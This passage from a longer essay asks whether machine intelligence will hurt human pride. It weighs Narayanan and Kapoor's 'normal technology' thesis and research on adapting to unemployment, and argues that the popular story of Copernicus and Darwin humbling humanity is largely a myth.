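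Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to take decades because several steps must happen first. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws change to suit them. Each step limits how fast change can happen, so a laboratory could make rapid progress while most offices changed little. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the costs of not modernising have become obvious.

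They therefore say that news of a better model should not change anyone's mind about their thesis. But they also make two predictions about AI's abilities. They think AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion will be hard to test, because observers may disagree about whether, for example, a gift to charity was against the giver's interests.

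In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a group including the blogger Scott Alexander disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, among them that AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is a nearly meaningless concept. Alexander argued that humans are unlikely to be near the limit of forecasting ability, because evolution never pushed them to reach it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from mastering tools, including AI, and isn't fixed by biology. They think a good team with good data can already forecast nearly as accurately as possible. If they are right, machines can't far surpass people in some kinds of thinking, and the condition Houle described would never fully arrive.

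The comparison with earlier technologies has a weakness. Electricity could not train the staff, rewrite the procedures or design the products that factories needed in order to use it. A sufficiently capable AI might do some of that, which would speed up steps that are supposed to be slow, though it still couldn't pass a law or make a hospital trust it.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in Seoul on 9 July, defended the framework as holding "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This was a concession, because in 2025 he and Kapoor had written that their thesis would hold even then. He was still not very worried, since he thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But he said that the jobs of the future would be radically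 different, and that programmers and AI researchers were having to adapt first. He advised them to build skills that complement AI rather than hurry to get rich before their skills lose value.

He has held this position since the Hugging Face attack, which came days after that talk. In October he made his case on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). An August essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's collection *At a glance* argues from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. A commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reported that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his mind, apparently meaning Narayanan's. That report is second-hand, and people could disagree about what "out of the box" covers.

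Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, objected to the word "normal" and its rhetorical use. Narayanan and Kapoor do offer the word partly as advice about how to treat AI. A teacher who hears that AI is normal might conclude that she has to let it into her classroom, but their argument gives her no reason to, since they reject the idea that a technology determines its own future.

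### What people get over and what they don't

Decades of research support Altman's remark that people can adapt to almost anything, and some of the findings are discouraging. After good or bad events, happiness tends to return towards its earlier level, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. One explanation is that people judge their lives against what they are used to, so a gain or a loss matters less once they have become used to it.

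The most famous evidence for this view is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 others for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82, a gap that could easily be chance. The paralysed people averaged 2.96, which was clearly lower, though people often cite the study as proof that accident victims end up as happy as everyone else. The researchers also had no ratings from before the win or the accident, so they couldn't show that anyone had returned to an earlier level of happiness.

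Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, can show whether people adapt to a change. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), by Richard Lucas, Andrew Clark, Yannis Georgellis and Ed Diener, used 15 years of a German panel survey in which more than 24,000 people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and then partly recovered, but on average it did not return to its earlier level, even after they found new jobs. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell as people who were unemployed for the first time, which is evidence against the idea that people cope better with practice.

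In 2008, the same four researchers published a paper using 20 years of data from the survey. Their results were consistent with complete recovery from divorce, the death of a husband or wife, and being laid off, but men who remained unemployed showed little sign of adapting. Together, the two papers suggest that being without a job does more harm than the initial loss of it, and that some of the harm can last after unemployment ends.

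Altman concedes that whole classes of jobs going away will be hard, and unemployment is the best-documented exception to his rule that people adapt. He has one good reply, which is that if much of the pain comes from failing to do what others expect, it could ease once machines do most of the work and people are no longer expected to have jobs. In a 2003 study of British data, Clark found that unemployment hurts people less when more of those around them are out of work too. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they reached retirement, although little else in their lives had changed, presumably because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. But the people who lose their jobs first would get no such relief, because most of their neighbours would still be working.

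People also adapt to good fortune, and Altman is counting on wealth to make up for lost jobs. If people get used to wealth as fast as he says they get used to wonders, it will be poor compensation. On this point, the later evidence favours him. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and found that winners of large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives, though the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller. Money does seem to help for a long time, but it will only make up for lost jobs if the people who lose them receive it.

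### News of life elsewhere

Research on reactions to possible alien life offers a rough comparison, since no experiment can have humanity discover a superior mind. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues, psychologists at Arizona State University, used software that counts the words in a text that fall into categories such as positive emotion, negative emotion, reward and risk. They began with press coverage, going back to 1967, of discoveries that might have hinted at alien life. Most of the language was positive, and writers focused more on the possible rewards than the risks, as Live Science reported in *Humans Would Be Cool with Finding Aliens*.

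Kwon and colleagues then asked 501 people online to write about how they, and humanity in general, would react to news that scientists had found microbes from beyond Earth. Both sets of answers were more positive than negative, but people expected to take the news better than everyone else would. About 500 other people read a real newspaper story. According to Astronomy's *A new study shows mankind's reaction to alien life*, half of them read about possible fossil microbes in a meteorite from Mars. The others read a 2010 article about the first synthetic life form made in a laboratory. Both groups wrote more positive words than negative ones, and the difference was larger for the meteorite. This hints that the results reflect more than a habit of writing cheerfully, according to Scientific American's *Is Humanity Ready for the Discovery of Alien Life?*

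Michael Varnum, who led the work, concluded that "if we find out we're not alone, we'll take the news rather well", according to ASU News' *The future of humans' relationship with space and alien life* (2018). His only evidence about intelligent life came from press coverage, not from asking people. Some of the articles in the first study covered a star whose irregular brightness might have been a sign of alien activity, as Live Science noted. In a later, unpublished analysis, he found mostly positive words in news coverage of the idea that 'Oumuamua, an object that passed through the solar system in 2017, might be a spaceship, but few people took that idea seriously enough to be frightened by it.

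A fossil microbe is no intellectual rival to people, so it threatens at most the belief that life exists only on Earth. People find it easier to be gracious about an imagined announcement than a real one, and they often misjudge how they will feel. A machine that does your job also stays after the announcement, improves by the following year, and has a cost your employer knows. People were also less pleased about life that scientists had made than about life that scientists had found, which suggests they may be less welcoming of intelligent machines, since people make those too.

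The gap between what participants expected of themselves and of humanity is more useful. Either most people underestimate how well others cope, or they overestimate how well they would cope themselves. Writers who foresee an identity crisis are usually predicting other people's feelings, as participants were when they answered about humanity.

### What this view predicts

If people adapt, someone who meets a machine better than she is at her own work should feel worse at first and then recover, even as the machine keeps improving. Freud's followers should expect the hurt to last as long as she takes pride in her ability at that work. If she never based her worth on that ability, she should hardly feel worse at all. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes with a single survey, for the same reason that they couldn't with Brickman's interviews. They would need ratings from the same people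 before the machine arrived and for several years afterwards.

Researchers would also have to separate the effect of being outperformed by a machine from the effect of losing a job. They could compare people whom a machine has replaced with people whose factory closed, and with people whom a machine outperforms but who keep their pay. Altman's view implies that those who keep their pay will recover fully. A lasting fall in their self-esteem would be good evidence for wounded pride. Professional chess players, whom computers overtook long ago, come close to being a group that is outperformed but still paid.

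Researchers can't use measures of happiness to decide between the view that people will adapt and the view that they will lose power, since Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could be content and still control very little. They would have to see whether workers who get over the shock also regain their bargaining power, or whether their share of income keeps falling while their satisfaction recovers.

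Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast can be tested without asking people how they feel. Under the forecast, even if a machine matches the people in some occupation at nearly all their tasks, those people's work should still change over many years, as firms, customers and laws catch up. The forecast would be wrong if employers replaced most of them within a year or two, and the same happened in one occupation after another.

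## Whether Copernicus humbled humanity

People who expect machine intelligence to hurt human pride are usually thinking of Nicolaus Copernicus, a Polish astronomer and church administrator who argued in a book of 1543 that the Earth turns on its axis and travels around the sun. Few of the many writers who recorded their views of the Earth's position, before and after 1543, thought it an honour. This counts against the usual story, which Freud told as his first blow to human pride, that Copernicus threw humanity out of the place of honour at the centre of the universe.

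Danielson (2001), a literary scholar at the University of British Columbia, collected much of the evidence in *The great Copernican cliché*. He starts by separating two beliefs that the story treats as one. Geocentrism is the astronomical claim that the Earth lies at the centre of the universe. Anthropocentrism is the belief that humans are the most important beings, or the purpose of the world. A proud Londoner once showed Danielson Piccadilly Circus and called it the centre of the universe, without making a claim about astronomy. Conversely, a person could believe that the Earth lay at the centre without thinking that this made its inhabitants important.

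### The bottom of the universe

Before Copernicus, educated Europeans learned their physics from Aristotle, who lived in the fourth century BC. He thought the universe was a finite ball with the stars on its outermost sphere. "Down" meant towards the centre of the ball, and "up" meant towards the stars. Earth was the heaviest of his four elements, so it sank to the centre, while fire rose. Singham (2007) points out in *The Copernican myths* that this explained why stones fall, why flames rise and why our planet is round. Aristotle thought the central place itself drew heavy things, whereas in Newton's physics the Earth's mass pulls them. He thought the Earth lay at the centre only because it was made of the heaviest matter.

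The centre was therefore the bottom of the universe. The Belgian historian of science Jean-François Stoffel explains why in *A Persistent Myth* (2022). People had always thought of the sky as the top, so once they came to think of the universe as a sphere, its bottom had to be the place farthest from the sky in every direction, which is the centre.

Several medieval writers readily inferred the Earth's low rank from its low position. The twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides wrote that an animal's heart sits in the middle of its body, where the other organs protect it, but that the universe is arranged the other way round, because bodies become darker, more solid and more inert the nearer they are to the centre. He also warned his readers not to suppose that the heavenly spheres and the angels existed for their sake. Thomas Aquinas, the most influential Christian philosopher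 of the Middle Ages, called the Earth the most material and coarsest of all bodies. Dante put hell inside the Earth and Satan at its exact midpoint, frozen in ice, which fit the physics of the time because fire was thought to belong higher up.

Renaissance writers also had a low opinion of the Earth's place at the centre of the universe. In 1486 the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico wrote of "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world". Montaigne, a quarter of a century after Copernicus's book, still described people as "lodged here in the dirt and filth of the world", as far as possible from the heavens. Arthur Lovejoy, an American historian of ideas, pointed out this view of the centre in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). He called the medieval universe diabolocentric, meaning that in purely spatial terms the devil was at its centre. In 1997 Rémi Brague, a French historian of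 philosophy, reviewed the medieval sources and found only one major figure who based human importance on the Earth's central position, the Jewish theologian Saadia Gaon, who died in 942.

### A promotion

If the centre was the bottom, then Copernicus had lifted the Earth out of it and put the sun there. Some of his readers saw it this way. In 1536 Cardinal Nicholas Schönberg wrote to encourage him to share his theory, and summarised it as putting the sun in the lowest, and therefore the central, place. Danielson suspects that this embarrassed Copernicus, who wrote a passage placing the sun on a royal throne in the middle of a beautiful temple. Copernicus, who is supposed to have ended anthropocentrism, was also more anthropocentric than Maimonides. He told the pope, in the letter that opens his book, that God had made the universe "for our sake".

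Galileo was delighted with the position Copernicus gave the Earth. In 1610, in the first published account of telescope observations of the sky, he argued that the Earth lights up the moon just as the moon lights up the Earth. He concluded that the Earth belongs in "the dance of the stars" and is not "the sump where the universe's filth and ephemera collect". In his *Dialogue* of 1632, his spokesman said that Copernicans wanted to ennoble the Earth by placing it in heaven.

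Johannes Kepler thought that God had made humans to contemplate the universe, and that they could not do so properly if they sat still at its centre. They needed to travel, with the Earth as their boat. He thought the Earth also had the best route, with Mercury, Venus and the sun on one side and Mars, Jupiter and Saturn on the other. He felt sorry for any inhabitants of Jupiter, and suggested that God had given them four moons to console them.

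Galileo and Kepler were trying to win people over, so they had reason to present the change as good news. But they would hardly have boasted of rescuing the Earth from a sump if their readers had thought of the centre as a place of honour. Their opponents described the centre similarly. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, defending the old astronomy in 1615, wrote that the Earth is very far from heaven and sits motionless at the centre of the world.

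### Why astronomers said no

Freud thought the blow fell only when people generally accepted Copernicus's theory, which took a long time. Danielson and Graney (2014) report in *The Case Against Copernicus* that by 1600, 57 years after Copernicus's book appeared, no more than a dozen serious astronomers had given up their belief in a motionless Earth.

Copernicus gave others few practical reasons to change their minds. According to Singham, Copernicus's system used more than thirty circles, as did the system of Ptolemy, the second-century astronomer whose geocentric tables were standard, and its predictions were no more accurate. It also reopened problems in physics that Aristotle had seemed to solve. Nobody could explain why stones fell towards the Earth if it was not at the centre of the universe, or what could keep something so heavy moving. Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer who made the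 best observations of the age, thought the Earth a "hulking, lazy body" unfit to move in this way.

Brahe had measurements on his side as well. If you hold up a finger and look at it with one eye and then the other, it seems to jump against the background. Stars ought to shift in a similar way as the Earth moves from one side of its orbit to the other. Astronomers call this shift parallax, and nobody could find it. Copernicus said the stars were too far away for the shift to show. But each star appeared to Brahe to have a small width, which he measured. He calculated that to look that wide from so far away, the stars would have to be about as wide as the Earth's whole orbit, which he thought absurd.

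Brahe's measurements and geometry were good. As Danielson and Graney explain, the apparent width of a star is an illusion that light waves create when they pass through an eye or a telescope, and nobody understood this until the nineteenth century. The Copernican Christoph Rothmann answered Brahe's data with a theological argument, that a great king needs a great palace, so an infinite God might well have made a universe of any size.

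In 1588 Brahe proposed a compromise in which the sun circles the Earth and the planets circle the sun. This fit Galileo's discoveries as well as Copernicus's theory did. In the mid-seventeenth century the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli weighed the arguments and rejected Copernicus's theory, mainly for Brahe's reasons. Robert Hooke of the Royal Society wrote in 1674 that nobody had yet found certain proof either way, although by then a growing majority of scientists accepted Copernicus's theory. Newton's physics explained in 1687 how the Earth could move, and Friedrich Bessel measured a star's parallax in 1838.

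Many people did object on religious grounds. Martin Luther complained in 1539, when he had only heard reports of the theory, that in the Bible, Joshua told the sun to stand still, not the Earth. Catholic universities taught parts of Copernicus's book for about sixty years before the Church turned against it in 1616, and it stayed on the list of forbidden books until 1835. The historian Thomas Kuhn listed the difficulties the theory raised for believers. If there were people on other planets, for example, they could hardly have descended from Adam, and it was hard to see how they could learn of Christ. Most of these difficulties concern whether Christianity is true. Kuhn also mentioned the loss of humanity's place between the devils and the angels, which is closer to what Freud meant.

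Anyone who put Brahe's doubts about a moving Earth down to injured pride would have missed a real problem, as with Dreyfus's doubts about AI. Brahe's problem was how large the stars would have to be if the Earth moved. The comparison with AI is limited because astronomers accepted Copernicus's theory slowly. Several generations had died before most experts believed that the Earth moved, so few people had to change their minds about it mid-career.

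### Who first told of a dethronement

In 1640, John Wilkins, an English clergyman who defended Copernicus, was still answering people who said that the Earth must be at the centre because it was vile and the centre was the worst place. He replied that nobody had proved the centre was the worst place.

The opposite story appeared soon afterwards in France. Cyrano de Bergerac's comic account of a voyage to the moon, published in 1657, mocked the arrogance of people who think nature exists only to serve them. In 1686 Bernard le Bouvier de Fontenelle published *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds*, in which a philosopher explains astronomy to a marquise. When she remarks that Copernicus had no great kindness for the Earth, the philosopher answers that he is extremely pleased with him "for having humbled the vanity of mankind", which had taken the best position in the universe for itself.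 By 1810 Goethe was writing as though everyone knew that the Earth had lost a "colossal privilege". The story is still respectable among scientists. In 1973 the physicists Stephen Hawking and George Ellis wrote that since Copernicus "we have been steadily demoted". Danielson quotes their remark as an example in *The Bones of Copernicus*.

Freud's defenders could point out that the story of a dethronement spread just as educated people were coming to accept Copernicus's theory, which fits his account. But Cyrano and Fontenelle describe the vanity of other people, and neither claims to feel humbled himself. Fontenelle plainly enjoys the dethronement, and the marquise, who comes closest to taking offence, is a character he invented.

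Nobody is sure how the mistake arose. Singham suggests that religious opponents of Copernicus may have appealed to people's pride to turn them against him, though the earliest writers known to have told the story supported him. Danielson has a better explanation. After Copernicus put the sun at the centre, the centre came to seem a place of honour, and later writers assumed that it had always been one.

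Some people did find the new universe distressing. The poet John Donne lamented that it was "all in pieces, all coherence gone", and the silence of infinite space frightened Pascal. Danielson accepts that many readers were bewildered, but he doesn't think they felt demoted. People can grieve for a place without having been proud of it. An acquaintance of Danielson's wept when his family left their basement flat for a spacious new house, because they had been so happy in the basement.

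Copernicus's theory upset the French astronomer and popular writer Camille Flammarion (1842–1925), whose case is well documented. In *Origine et constitution d'un mythe historiographique* (2012), Stoffel describes how Flammarion's pious mother hoped he would become a priest. As a fervent young man, more than three centuries after Copernicus's book, he realised that on a turning globe the direction that is up at eight in the morning is down at eight in the evening, and he could no longer see where Jesus could have ascended to. He wrote that the whole Christian edifice seemed to collapse through this one crack. He lost his religion, which is different from the loss of rank that Freud described.

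Nearly all of this evidence comes from learned men, so it can't show what a farmer or a midwife felt on hearing that the Earth moved. Still, there is little sign that the news hurt human pride. This weakens both the argument that AI will hurt people as Copernicus did and Jackelén's consoling remark that humanity has coped quite well with the earlier insults. If the first insult hardly hurt anyone, people's recovery from it is weak evidence that they will get over another.

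### What people did take pride in

It would also be wrong to conclude that people before Copernicus were humble. *Great Chain* and its successors dealt mainly with the centre, and medieval writers had other reasons to think well of themselves. A 2023 paper, *Was there an association made between Geocentrism and Anthropocentrism*, re-examines the writers Danielson cited. Aquinas did call the Earth the coarsest of bodies, but he also wrote that the human soul surpasses the heavenly bodies far more than they surpass the human body, so it is reasonable to think that they exist for our sake. In the same speech that mentions the filthy parts of the world, Pico has God tell Adam that he was put at the centre so that he could look around more easily. Montaigne goes on, in the passage cited, to ridicule a creature that lives in the dirt and imagines itself above the moon.

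Pico's idea that the centre offers a good view was old. The Roman philosopher Seneca had written that nature put people in the middle of creation so that they could see all of it. *Quote of the Day* (2012), a blog post, notes that this is the only ancient text in Hans Blumenberg's history of Copernicanism that treats the central position as a privilege. Kepler also valued the Earth's position for what it let people see and understand, but he thought a moving planet gave the better view.

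Stoffel thinks that historians who corrected the old story risk simply reversing it. Their account doesn't explain why medieval thinkers ranked humans above the stars and only a little below the angels, yet placed them in the worst part of the universe. Others had explained this through Christian doctrine, above all the belief that God made humans in his own image. Stoffel found an explanation in the astronomy itself. The Earth was poor and low, but it stayed still while the splendid heavens went round it and supplied its needs. Many geocentrists took this as confirmation that the universe existed for humanity. So there was some anthropocentrism in geocentrism, but it rested on the Earth's immobility. The Earth's central position mattered only later, when people were already losing it.

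Stoffel mostly cites his own earlier research for this, but the first people to mock the old view support him, since they ridiculed the idea that the heavens serve us. Cyrano compares making the sun circle the Earth to turning the fireplace around a lark to roast it. Fontenelle makes fun of people who believed that all the heavenly bodies took the trouble to revolve just to light the Earth.

### From position to intelligence

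According to Stoffel, the story took its modern form between 1835 and 1925. He starts with Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who founded positivism, the view that real knowledge comes only from science. Comte taught in 1835 that the discovery of the Earth's motion had undermined all theology, because theology depended on a universe arranged for humans. He admitted that the discovery had deeply humiliated human vanity, but added, following the astronomer Laplace, that it had given people a higher sense of their "true intellectual dignity", because they had worked out the truth against all appearances. If the universe had been made for us, he argued, we would deserve no credit and could only enjoy our good luck "with stupid inertia".

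In 1868 the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel compared the founders of evolutionary theory to Copernicus, saying that they had destroyed the anthropocentric error as he had destroyed the geocentric one. The comparison spread quickly among opponents of the Catholic Church, and Freud later extended it to include himself.

Stoffel distinguishes three readings of the supposed humiliation, which he thinks followed one another. In the optimistic reading, Comte's, losing the central position freed people from an illusion. In the nostalgic reading, the loss destroyed a world where they had felt at home. In the last, they are resigned to it.

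On the optimistic reading, the ancients had a dignity that came from the place God gave them, and the moderns replaced it with one they earned through intelligence and courage. This makes the humiliation flattering. Danielson sums up the attitude as "We're truly very special because we've shown that we're not so special." Stoffel thinks this flattery is why people cling to a story that historians have been correcting for most of a century.

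Stoffel doesn't discuss machines, so what follows is an inference from his argument. Machine intelligence at or above human level would threaten the kind of human dignity that Comte offered, but it would do much less damage to the medieval belief that Comte's version replaced. Aquinas also valued reason, and he thought the rational soul put humans above the stars. But he ranked angels above people as reasoners, and he didn't think this made the human soul any less valuable. Comte's followers can't say the same about machines, because they base human dignity on what people find out for themselves.

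If machines came to make nearly all discoveries, people could still be proud of their ancestors for discovering that the Earth moves. But they would be living comfortably on knowledge they had done nothing to earn, a kind of life Comte despised. He might reply that people built the machines, so the discoveries are still their work. That argument is reasonable for the engineers, but it gives everyone else less to be proud of, and it weakens if machines design their own successors.

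Comte replaced one source of human dignity with another, and people may do so again. The nineteenth-century American historian John Fiske was already amused by the idea that God would care for humans only if they lived at the centre of the universe. Stoffel thinks Fiske gave up that central place so easily because he had already found humanity a new one in biology. Safranski's living spirit and Tegmark's *Homo sentiens* look like a further change in the source of dignity, from intelligence to feeling, after the earlier change from position to intelligence.

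## Whether Darwin humbled humanity

The case that Charles Darwin hurt human pride is stronger than the case that Copernicus did, because some of Darwin's readers complained that he had hurt theirs. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin argued that living species descend from earlier ones, mainly through natural selection. Individuals vary, and those whose variations suit their surroundings leave more offspring, so the species changes over many generations. He barely mentioned humans in the book because he feared the subject would prejudice readers against the theory. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he traced human ancestry back through monkeys and marsupials to ancient fishes, and argued that the human mind differs from an animal's only in degree. Freud listed this as the biological blow to human pride.

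### Pain and ridicule

Adam Sedgwick, the Cambridge geologist who had taught Darwin, received an early copy of *Origin* and wrote to him within a week that he had read it "with more pain than pleasure" (quoted in Larson, *The Reception of Darwinism in the Nineteenth Century*, 2009). Sedgwick thought the glory of biology was that it linked the material world to the moral one, and that if anyone could break the link, humanity would suffer a damage "that might brutalise it". He feared that people would behave worse as well as think less of themselves.

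Another critic came closer to what Freud had in mind, writing that Darwinism "tears the crown from our heads; it treats us as bastards and not sons" (quoted by the historian of science Ronald Numbers in the Christian History Institute's *Wrestling with doubt*). The Times reviewed *Descent* so harshly that Thomas Stebbing, an Anglican clergyman, answered the review in *Nature* that April, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2010), a bookseller's blog.

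The reactions to *Descent* that the writer Adrian Woolfson described in the New Statesman in May 2026 were more mixed than his claim that the book destroyed humankind's apparent dignity "in an instant". Many of them come from James Costa and Elizabeth Yale's new edition of the book. A few months after publication, Darwin told his daughter Henrietta that he had been "hardly at all abused". In July 1871 the *Edinburgh Review* criticized his evidence, complaining that he had drawn very wide conclusions from very few facts. When Cambridge gave him an honorary degree in 1877, undergraduates dangled a stuffed monkey in a cap and gown from the gallery. They may have been joking about something that worried them, but they seem to have enjoyed themselves.

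Darwin's most awkward critic was Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently. In 1869 Wallace argued that selection could have given a "savage" a brain only slightly better than an ape's, because he needed nothing more, yet his brain was nearly equal to that of an average member of a learned society. Wallace concluded that a higher intelligence must have stepped in. Darwin wrote to Wallace that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child". Answering Wallace was one of Darwin's main aims in *Descent*, according to *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* (Hale, 2021). Darwin replied that morality had grown out of the affection between parents and children and the advantage that cooperative groups had over others.

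Wallace had raised a real question about how selection could produce an ability before anyone needed it, even if a follower of Freud could say that he lost his nerve when the theory reached humans. Darwin thought the question deserved a long answer. Larson's account of the general public supports Freud better. Most Europeans and Americans went on rejecting human evolution long after 1871, and Larson thinks this was because the gap between their minds and an animal's looked too great and they "felt themselves superior to other animals".

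### A ladder with people at the top

By 1859 the British public had been arguing about evolution for decades. In *Darwinism and Victorian Values*, Bowler (1992) describes how the Scottish anatomist Robert Grant promoted it in the 1820s and 1830s as part of a campaign for social reform. In 1844 Robert Chambers anonymously published *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, which presented evolution as the steady unfolding of God's plan. Conservative naturalists attacked the book, but it had a far greater impact than historians used to think. The philosopher Herbert Spencer was arguing for evolution in the early 1850s. People therefore had time to get used to the idea. Bowler finds that by the end of the 1860s they largely took evolution for granted, although many still made an exception for the human mind.

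Many Victorians accepted a more flattering version of evolution than Darwin's. Darwin pictured a branching tree on which each species adapts to its own surroundings and none is the purpose of the others. They gave the tree a central trunk that led up to mankind. The anatomist Richard Owen had already written in 1849 that nature had advanced "with slow and stately steps" until it reached the human form. In this view, humans had not been created separately, but they were the goal of evolution. Herbert Spencer added that animals advanced through effort and passed on what they gained, and many Protestants outside the Church of England could accept this because it resembled their belief in hard work.

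Darwin encouraged readers to find evolution flattering. At the end of *Origin* he called the production of the higher animals the most exalted result we can conceive, and in *Descent* he wrote that humans could hope for a still higher destiny because they had risen to their place instead of starting there. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie recalled that when he read Darwin and Spencer, "light came as in a flood", because he learned that man had risen from lower forms and had no instinct for his own degradation. The American women's rights campaigner Elizabeth Cady Stanton welcomed evolution because, if the story of the Fall was a myth, nobody could go on blaming women for Eve's part in it.

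Bowler (2005), in *Revisiting the Eclipse of Darwinism*, calls Darwin a catalyst who shocked scientists into taking evolution seriously, though many of his supporters avoided the most disturbing part of the theory, that natural selection has no goal. Darwin was also the only evolutionist of his century to predict that human ancestors first diverged from the apes by walking upright on open ground, and that greater intelligence came later. On this account, humans owe their minds to an unplanned sequence of events. Biologists widely doubted natural selection around 1900, and Darwin's full theory did not prevail until the 1930s. When Freud announced the biological blow in 1917, many people who believed in evolution probably still thought it had been leading up to humans.

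Freud's defenders could answer that people reshaped Darwin's theory because the original version hurt. That is plausible, and Bowler does say that Darwin's opponents saw the theory's implications more clearly than its supporters did. But if most people adjusted the theory until it flattered them, they avoided the injury, and the episode shows how good people are at avoiding such injuries more than how badly the injuries hurt.

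People who saw evolution as a ladder could also worry about slipping back down it. In 1879 the zoologist E. Ray Lankester pointed out that some simple animals descend from more complex ones that degenerated after taking up an easier way of life. He compared them with human cultures that had mastered their surroundings so thoroughly that nothing pushed them to develop further. Bowler thinks H. G. Wells probably based the feeble people of the future in *The Time Machine* (1895) on this idea. Lankester's fear fits a world of very capable machines better than Freud's does, because it concerns the effects of comfort on people more than their ancestry.

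### What the press minded, and who lost their faith

In *Darwin and the General Reader*, first published in the late 1950s, the Swedish scholar Alvar Ellegård surveyed more than a hundred British newspapers and periodicals from 1859 to 1872. He found that scientific and literary journals discussed *Origin* immediately, while the popular press largely ignored it until its implications for theology and the nature of man became clear. Each social group then responded according to its own politics and religion. He also found that the public generally came to accept evolution but ignored or rejected natural selection.

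This partly supports Freud. Readers had little interest in pigeons and barnacles until the argument extended to humans. But if pride in being human had driven the response, people of every party should have reacted in roughly the same way.

Numbers reports that the sociologist Susan Budd tested the familiar claim that Darwin's theory also led many Victorians to lose their religion. She studied 150 British secularists and freethinkers who lived between 1850 and 1950, working largely from obituaries in the journals of secularist societies. Only two mentioned having read Darwin, or his champion Thomas Henry Huxley, before losing their faith. The causes she found were mostly moral and political. Some had read the Bible closely, or critics of it such as Thomas Paine, while others had come to think Christian doctrines wicked or ministers politically reactionary. Many resented having to hide their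 opinions to keep a job, or having to attend church to receive charity.

Individual cases show how easily people blame a famous book for a loss of faith that had other causes. Samuel Butler, who wrote the letter about machines from New Zealand, supposedly told a friend that *Origin* had destroyed his belief in a personal God. But before it came out, he had already quarrelled with his father, a minister, and refused to become a clergyman. He gave up praying the night before he sailed for New Zealand. Darwin rejected Christianity less for scientific reasons than because he found eternal punishment "a damnable doctrine". Historical criticism of the Bible caused the crisis of faith that George Frederick Wright, an American minister and geologist, had in the 1890s. An essay on The Victorian Web attributes the emphasis on lost faith to twentieth-century historians, who took stories of it as typical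 of a period when church attendance may have been the highest in British history.

Budd's count has limits. The obituaries were mainly of men who had led secularist societies, and a person can absorb an idea without reading the book. She also looked only at people who stopped believing, so she could not have found believers who were hurt by the theory but kept their faith. Her result is good evidence against the claim that Darwin caused a widespread loss of faith, but weaker evidence about whether he hurt human pride.

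Numbers did find real agony in the American naturalist Joseph LeConte, who wrote of wrestling with a "demon of materialism" whose icy breath withered everything beautiful. His two-year-old daughter had died in 1861, and he clung to the belief in immortality. Evolution distressed him because it seemed to make people merely material, and so mortal, not because it wounded his pride. By the late 1870s he had become an enthusiastic evolutionist. He eventually gave up heaven, the divinity of Christ and most other Christian doctrines, but never personal immortality.

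### What Americans believe now

Freud thought a discovery deals its blow when people generally recognise it. In the United States that has only partly happened with Darwin's. In May 2024 Gallup asked 1,024 adults which of three statements came closest to their view of human origins. *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* reports that 37 per cent thought God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years, 34 per cent thought humans developed over millions of years with God guiding the process, and 24 per cent thought God had no part in that process. A Research Co. poll, *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026), used different wording and found that 39 per cent of Americans favoured recent creation.

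Americans have moved slowly but clearly towards accepting evolution without God. In 1982, when Gallup first asked the question, 44 per cent chose recent creation and 9 per cent chose evolution without God (Gallup, 2024). More than 150 years after *Descent*, about seven in ten Americans still believe God had a part in making humans. Those who believe God guided evolution have in effect kept the compromise of Asa Gray, a Harvard botanist and friend of Darwin, who thought that God had supplied the useful variations.

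The polls can't show why people reject human evolution, but the results make general human pride an unlikely main reason. Only 20 per cent of Canadians in the Research Co. poll favoured recent creation, about half the American share, and Canadians are unlikely to be half as proud of being human. In Gallup's survey the figure was 26 per cent among college graduates and 49 per cent among people with no more than a high school education, and 55 per cent among Republicans and 24 per cent among Democrats. Religion, schooling and loyalty to one's own side explain such differences better. If people treat machine intelligence in the same way, many may never agree that a machine thinks, and their beliefs may depend mostly on which group they belong to.

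### Ranking other people below

Some people adjusted to evolution in a way that did great harm. Darwin wanted to show that no gulf separated humans from animals, so he credited animals with more thought and some people with less. He suggested that an old dog with a good memory might reflect on its past pleasures, and he wrote that the hard-working wife of a "degraded Australian savage" could reflect very little on her own existence. He knew nothing of what such a woman thought. He needed examples of people who stood between himself and the apes, and he chose people his society already despised.

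Racial ranking was much older than the theory of evolution. Josiah Nott and George Gliddon argued in *Types of Mankind* (1854) that God had created the races separately, and they used this to defend slavery. Darwin rejected their theory and held that all humans share the same ancestors. But people who accepted common ancestry still ranked the races. Wallace argued in an 1864 paper that natural selection had developed the minds of some races further than others, and he placed "the wonderful intellect of the Germanic races" far in front. Anthropologists ranked living societies on a scale of progress and treated those at the bottom as relics of an early stage.

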